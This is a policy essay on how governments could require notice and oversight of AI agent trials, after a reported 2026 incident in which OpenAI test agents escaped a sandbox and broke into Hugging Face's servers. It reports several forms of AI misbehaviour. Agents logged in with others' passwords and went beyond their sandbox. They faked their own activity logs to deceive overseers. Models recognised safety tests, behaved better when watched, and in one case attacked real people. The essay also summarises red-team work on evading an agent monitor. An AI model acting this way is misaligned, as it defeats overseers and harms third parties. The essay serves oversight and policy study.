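OpenAI made changes without a regulator's order, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and isolated the internal model responsible for most of the intrusion. Under a new rule that nobody outside the company can enforce, staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

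### California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), from a law firm, lists the main kinds of incident:

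- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

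At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The closest match in the statute is deception of the developer, since METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But the statute excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* applies that exclusion to OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking of a set target, not deception of OpenAI. Even without the exclusion, the state would have had to show that the deception increased a catastrophic risk.

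The office defended the law by saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since a state office could be overwhelmed by reports of routine break-ins, but a threshold of death or injury suits cars better than software. When an agent goes wrong, it will usually take data, spend money or damage a system, and under SB 53 a developer could see this happen many times without having to report it. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, by contrast, covers many minor collisions.

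In one respect, the law does cover models that the public never uses. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, so the public sees neither. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

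It is hard to tell whether companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date" whether any were. Companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control.

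After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits. Auditors reviewing safety practices might have asked which tests the monitors covered, though the veto makes this impossible to check. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation of the hack, but without a duty to report, that inquiry depended on Hugging Face and OpenAI going public.

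New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but that doesn't help if an event falls below the reporting threshold. Illinois has passed a law of the same type. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes a similar case. On this view, SB 53 exists mainly to produce evidence for later laws, and California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That is a fair standard, and SB 53 failed to meet it in its first large test.

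### Europe's notices and incident reports

The EU's notification regime for AI covers models, not tests. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the criteria for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a set amount of training computation. The notice doesn't describe how the developer will test the model. Among other duties, Article 55 requires the developer to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one does not admit wrongdoing. That assurance matters because fear of lawsuits seems to have kept many injuries out of medical device companies' files.

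It is unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit either category well. OpenAI still reported the wiki. It did not report the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company. Herbosch (2026), writing for Lawfare, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that later incidents may not be.

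Outsiders also cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the wiki "without undue delay". On 7 September the Commission said it had received the report but did not disclose when OpenAI sent it, according to Euronews (2026). Agents had been using the site in the spring, and OpenAI's officials had known for weeks before the news broke on 4 September. If the report arrived before then, the duty gave regulators information that the public lacked, but if it arrived later, journalists had revealed the matter before OpenAI reported it.

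### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, as Euronews first reported (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

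On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

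The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October because the incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc's article describes getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents inside Hugging Face's servers were in the real world. But OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, and it would be odd for an escape to turn a laboratory test into one after the fact.

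Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. It best fits the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, and two of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were products by the time Anthropic reported the incidents. The duty to assess risks applies to products, and a developer would struggle to argue that testing one is only research. Where a model is sold may also matter, and the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

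Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest power, recalling a model from the market, suits the problem badly because OpenAI's internal model was never on the market. A regulator would need the power to stop a test. The EU gives national authorities that power for high-risk systems under Article 60, but there is no clear equivalent for a company's internal tests.

### Washington's voluntary framework

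The United States has no general federal law on AI. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Anthropic pulled both, including Fable 5, which had been on general sale for three days. Both returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

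Another Lawfare article argued in October 2026 that the result is a licensing system in practice. The June withdrawal illustrates the reasoning. A developer may decline to show its model to officials, but they can use export controls to take the model away from its customers a few days after launch. Any company planning a launch will therefore prefer to ask first and wait for reassurance, so the access period starts to work like an application.

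However, the framework lacks most of what makes an approval regime tolerable. California must tell a robotaxi company what to submit and give reasons if it refuses approval. The framework has no published standard that a model must meet, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Drone operators spent years guessing what the FAA wanted in a waiver application, and AI developers may be in a worse position. Still, one order and one request are thin evidence of a system. Several bills in Congress would replace the framework with an open procedure.

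The framework also covers the release of models, so it would not have applied to the tests that went wrong. Officials could have spent 30 days examining every model OpenAI planned to sell and still not have seen the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most detailed outside account of that attack came from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, which published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI gave them access to the agents' records but set limits. The review covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated the problem. The main question about OpenAI's conduct, why the warning in late May led nowhere, was therefore outside their remit.

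Both companies have since made more lasting arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four groups that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

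People with this kind of access find things that a form would not reveal. Two researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to get past the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided detection. When the work began, the system did not cover one major kind of training run. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Arizona's officials had no one in a position to discover that Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos of their drivers.

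The companies choose which evaluators to let in and on what terms, so evaluators depend on them much as ethics boards depend on trial sponsors. Unlike the evaluators, an ethics board can refuse a trial. Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, but bank examiners answer to a regulator that can order the bank to stop. If METR's staff saw that agents were online without permission, as OpenAI's own team did in late May, they could warn the company and eventually write about it, but they could not halt the test.

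## What a notice for an AI agent trial would have to contain

A pedestrian hit by a Waymo can identify the car from its number plate and the company name on its door. The police come to the scene, and the city that owns the street can ask questions. Hugging Face had no such help when agents broke into its servers in July 2026, and had to wait for OpenAI to tell it whose agents they were.

A notice for a car test can be short because much of what it leaves out is clear from the street where the test takes place. An AI agent doesn't operate on a street, so the company would have to provide that information itself.

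### Replacing the number plate, the map and the police

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to make agents easier to follow. A company could identify its agent with a digital certificate, which the agent would present when it opens a shop's website. The shop's server would check the signature, which only the company's private key could have produced, and look up the trial in a public register that lists a phone number.

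An agent that logs in with somebody else's password, as OpenAI's agents did, would not show its certificate. Identifiers therefore help mainly with ordinary mistakes, such as 300 orders for the same kettle. A shop that can recognise agents can also block them or charge them more. Few companies would use identifiers voluntarily for that reason, so the rule would have to cover every company.

A route map wouldn't work for an agent either. Uber's software drove only on streets the company had mapped, but an agent can use any website it can find and log in to. The company can instead list the sites the agent may use, the accounts it may open and the money it may spend. Controls outside the agent should enforce these limits, such as a payment card that refuses any order above $200, and someone should test them before the trial starts. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access during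 its hacking tests, but they did.

When a trial crosses borders, it is unclear who should receive the notice. Under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, the testing plan goes to the country where the test takes place. That works for a test in a hospital, but a user in Ohio may send an agent to an online shop in Portugal. A simpler rule would have the company file where it is based and where its users live, with a public register that the Portuguese shop could search.

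Counting vehicles is a workable way to limit a delivery robot trial because somebody has to build each robot. But a company can start ten thousand more copies of an AI agent in an afternoon, and one agent can start others to help it. The notice should therefore cap users, tasks and spending. It also needs a fixed definition of "task", since a company that counts every click as a task could make its incident rate look a hundred times lower without changing the agent. Defining a task as one instruction from one user, whether or not the agent completes it, would make the count harder to inflate.

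The company can also replace an agent's model overnight without changing the app that users see. A new model, a new permission or a weaker safeguard should require a new notice. Smaller adjustments happen too often for that, so the company could report them afterwards, as sponsors of US device trials do. Commenters in California found a similar duty for robotaxis unclear, which is a reason to list the changes that require a new notice instead of relying on the word "material". A start-up that rents its model from a larger developer may not know when the model changes, so its contract would have to require the developer to tell it.

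Bystanders can see a crash, but most of what an agent does is visible only in its logs, so somebody has to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard this is. In July the company, which held all the records, searched its test transcripts for break-ins and found three. In August, while assembling records for METR, its staff came across transcripts the search had missed, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

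As well as promising to keep logs, the notice should state who will search them, how often and for what. The logs should be stored where the agent cannot write to them, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs. Because the logs will contain records of people's shopping, the company should keep them itself and give officials extracts on request.

Near misses matter more for agents than for cars, because the actual harm may never be traced. For a purchasing agent, near misses would include an order that the payment card refused, an attempt to open a site not on its approved list, and a purchase the user cancelled because the agent had misunderstood. The authority should define these events itself, as California did with hard braking.

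Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the agents. A safety driver can brake, but nobody can watch ten thousand shopping trips at once. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. OpenAI presumably had that ability before the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody used it in time. A notice should therefore name a person with the authority to stop the agents and set a time limit for doing so. That person must also be able to cancel logins and payment cards, because switching off the model does not recall an order or close an account.

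### A draft notice for 10,000 shoppers

Suppose a company wants 10,000 people to try an agent that buys household goods for them. The limits below are examples, and an authority might choose others.

| Item | What the company files, 30 days before the start |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Company, insurer, and the name and version of the model, with its supplier |
| What the agent may do | Buy household goods from 40 listed shops, up to $200 an order and $500 a month for each user. No medicines, subscriptions or new accounts |
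| Size and dates | 1,000 users in March, then 10,000 in April and May, each giving it about ten tasks a month |
| Consent | Users agree in advance and can leave at any time. Shops can refuse the agent |
| Identification | A certificate that leads to this notice on a public register |
| Records | Every page, message and order, kept for two years where the agent cannot alter them. Staff search them weekly for the events listed below |
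| Who can stop it | A named duty manager, reachable day and night, who can cut off every copy and its payment cards within 15 minutes. The company rehearses this before March |
| Serious incidents, reported within 72 hours | A loss above $1,000 to anyone, entry to a system without permission, a leak of personal data, or an action the agent concealed from its user |
| Near misses, reported monthly with the number of tasks | Refused payments, attempts to leave the listed shops, and orders cancelled because of the agent's mistake |
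| Changes | A new notice, and a new 30-day wait, for a different model, a new permission or a weaker safeguard |
| Grounds for an official order to stop | A serious incident, a breach of any limit above, or a false statement |

The spending limits cap what users can lose. If the agent wasted every user's full allowance, the loss would be $500,000 in March and $5 million in each of the next two months, or $10.5 million in all, which an insurer can price. The limits do not cap the harm to a shop whose customer database the agent enters, so the draft treats any such entry as serious, whatever it costs. The Hugging Face break-in would have counted as serious under the draft, though it fell below the threshold in California's SB 53.

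The 15-minute limit matters because a fault in one copy of the agent would be in all of them. In April the users would give the agent about 3,300 tasks a day. If a bad update spoiled every task, a stop within 15 minutes would limit the damage to about 35 tasks. Texas can take 34 days to suspend a robotaxi company that contests the decision, and in that time the agent would handle about 113,000 tasks.

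### What a quiet trial would prove

By the end of March, the trial would have covered about 10,000 tasks. If the company had noticed no serious incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 10,000, using the 3/n rule at 95% confidence. The table shows what that rate would mean after a general release, and how much depends on whether the company notices its incidents.

| Tasks with no serious incident noticed | Possible incidents in the next 10 million tasks, if the company notices all of them | If it notices one in five |
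|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (March) | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 200,000 (April and May) | 150 | 750 |

Meta's Muse, which has more than 10 million accounts, would reach 10 million tasks in three days if each account gave it ten tasks a month.

The company can estimate what share of incidents it notices by planting some. It might arrange 100 faulty orders at shops that have agreed to take part, without telling the staff who search the logs. If the staff find 20, the company is noticing about one in five, though with only 100 planted orders the true share could be from about 13% to 29%. The share of real incidents it notices may be lower, because planted faults tend to be the kind somebody thought of.

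The bound assumes that the tasks in the trial resemble those that come later. Forty familiar shops in spring are a poor sample of the whole internet in December, when fake shops target Christmas shoppers. A change of model also restarts the count, because 100,000 clean tasks with the old model are weak evidence about its replacement. The draft therefore permits a larger trial after March but does not justify lifting all the limits in June.

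### Models that recognise tests

Companies will want to attach the results of their own safety tests, but those results are becoming harder to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

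This would matter little if models behaved the same whether or not they were told they were being tested, but the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative.

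In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

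Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without that estimate, an official can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

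A Volvo's emergency brakes work the same way on a test track as on a street, but a model can behave differently in a laboratory than in public. Records from a small real trial are therefore worth more than a high laboratory score, which supports letting limited trials begin. Real trials still carry risk, because models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people in one of AISI's tests, and that in reconstructions it often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation.

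The draft notice therefore relies on limits and records, and does not require test scores. Any scores a company chooses to attach will be more convincing if the evaluators could examine the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026), a safety organisation, argues that outside evaluators need that access because a deceptive model could recognise a test, appear harmless in it, and act differently after release.

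### Registration, approval or lawsuits

People who favour registration would require only a filing like this one and the reports that follow it. Political opinion has moved towards their position. OpenAI once advocated licences for the most powerful models, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks instead.

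Under a pure notification regime, the company writes its own limits, so a careless one could file a notice with a $20,000 spending cap that covers every shop on the internet, and the official would have no power to refuse it. In September, a coalition of campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued more broadly to the Senate that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards and that independent audits should be compulsory.

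Registration can meet much of this objection if the authority publishes standard limits in advance. Trials within those limits would need only a notice, and others would need approval. European drone rules already work like this. The authority would still need staff who read the filings and can stop a trial. Without them, the public register would mostly help people understand an accident afterwards.

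Supporters of approval want an official to decide first. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over medicines, and Carson Ezell examined that model in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). By approval regulation they mean a system in which the developer must run certain experiments and the government grants a licence based at least partly on the results. They found several ways in which it fits advanced AI badly:

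- A pill is the same in the trial and the pharmacy. It is hard to define the product when an agent combines a model, instructions, tools and access to accounts, any of which can change.
- A drug trial measures outcomes that researchers chose beforehand. Nobody can yet list all the harms an AI system might do, let alone give them probabilities.
- The harm may spread beyond the people who use the product.
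- Several firms share responsibility, so an official may approve a start-up's agent when the danger lies in a model from another company.

Carpenter and Ezell think better testing methods and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems with approval. Better testing has since become harder because some AI models can recognize when they are being tested. Still, unlike a notice, approval lets an official ask an awkward question while the company is waiting for a decision, as Pennsylvania did with its self-driving applicants.

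The choice between requiring approval and requiring only notice may depend on how many staff the regulator has. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, to assess new models before release. It concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. It also counted roughly five leading developers, few enough that the government might do the assessments itself. That is a good answer to the staffing problem for models, but not for agents, because thousands of firms can build an agent on a rented model. An office that had to approve every shopping assistant would soon be approving them by default, without review.

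Others would require no filing and let the courts deal with harm. Gabriel Weil, who wants tort law at the centre of AI governance, has also proposed punitive damages for small accidents that reveal the risk of a disaster too large for any company to pay for. This would make developers care about near misses without officials having to define them. Like any use of liability, it works only if the victim knows whom to sue and the company can pay.

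Identifiers, logs and insurance would fix much of that weakness, so relying on liability conflicts less with registration than it seems to. A defender of liability can accept a duty to keep records, because lawsuits need evidence, while rejecting any official review. The two sides would still disagree about harm that money can't put right, such as the publication of somebody's medical records.

### Three bills in Congress

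By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI, the most advanced models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws, which avoids the main complaint Bullock (2026) made about the earlier Great American AI Act in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock called that act the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful on balance.

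The FRONTIER Act is closest to registration. Its July version set requirements, varying with the developer's size, for model cards (documents describing a model), independent audits and incident reports, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. OpenAI backed the idea of outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, which could let a developer look for a lenient auditor, just as the sponsor of a device trial can look for a lenient ethics board. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, replies in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. That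 works only if somebody checks the outcomes, which requires good incident reports.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would be an improvement if it replaced private requests with published rules. But approval before release would have come too late for the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Independent monitors inside the companies might address this, because they could see a test before anybody planned a release. Schiff (2026) called them one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September.

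The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Republican Celeste Maloy and two Democrats, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of this would start only after 18 months, by which time several generations of models may have been released and replaced. The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt a system almost immediately, but someone would first have to know there was an emergency, and the evaluators who might notice one would arrive later.

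The White House is moving faster than Congress on safety audits. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

The bills would probably not require the company with 10,000 shoppers to file anything, because they are aimed at the developers of the most advanced models and this company rents one. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might apply to the model's developer if the agent harmed a shop. But the shop would first have to find out whose agent it was, and the bills' main provisions do not include a public register where it could look.
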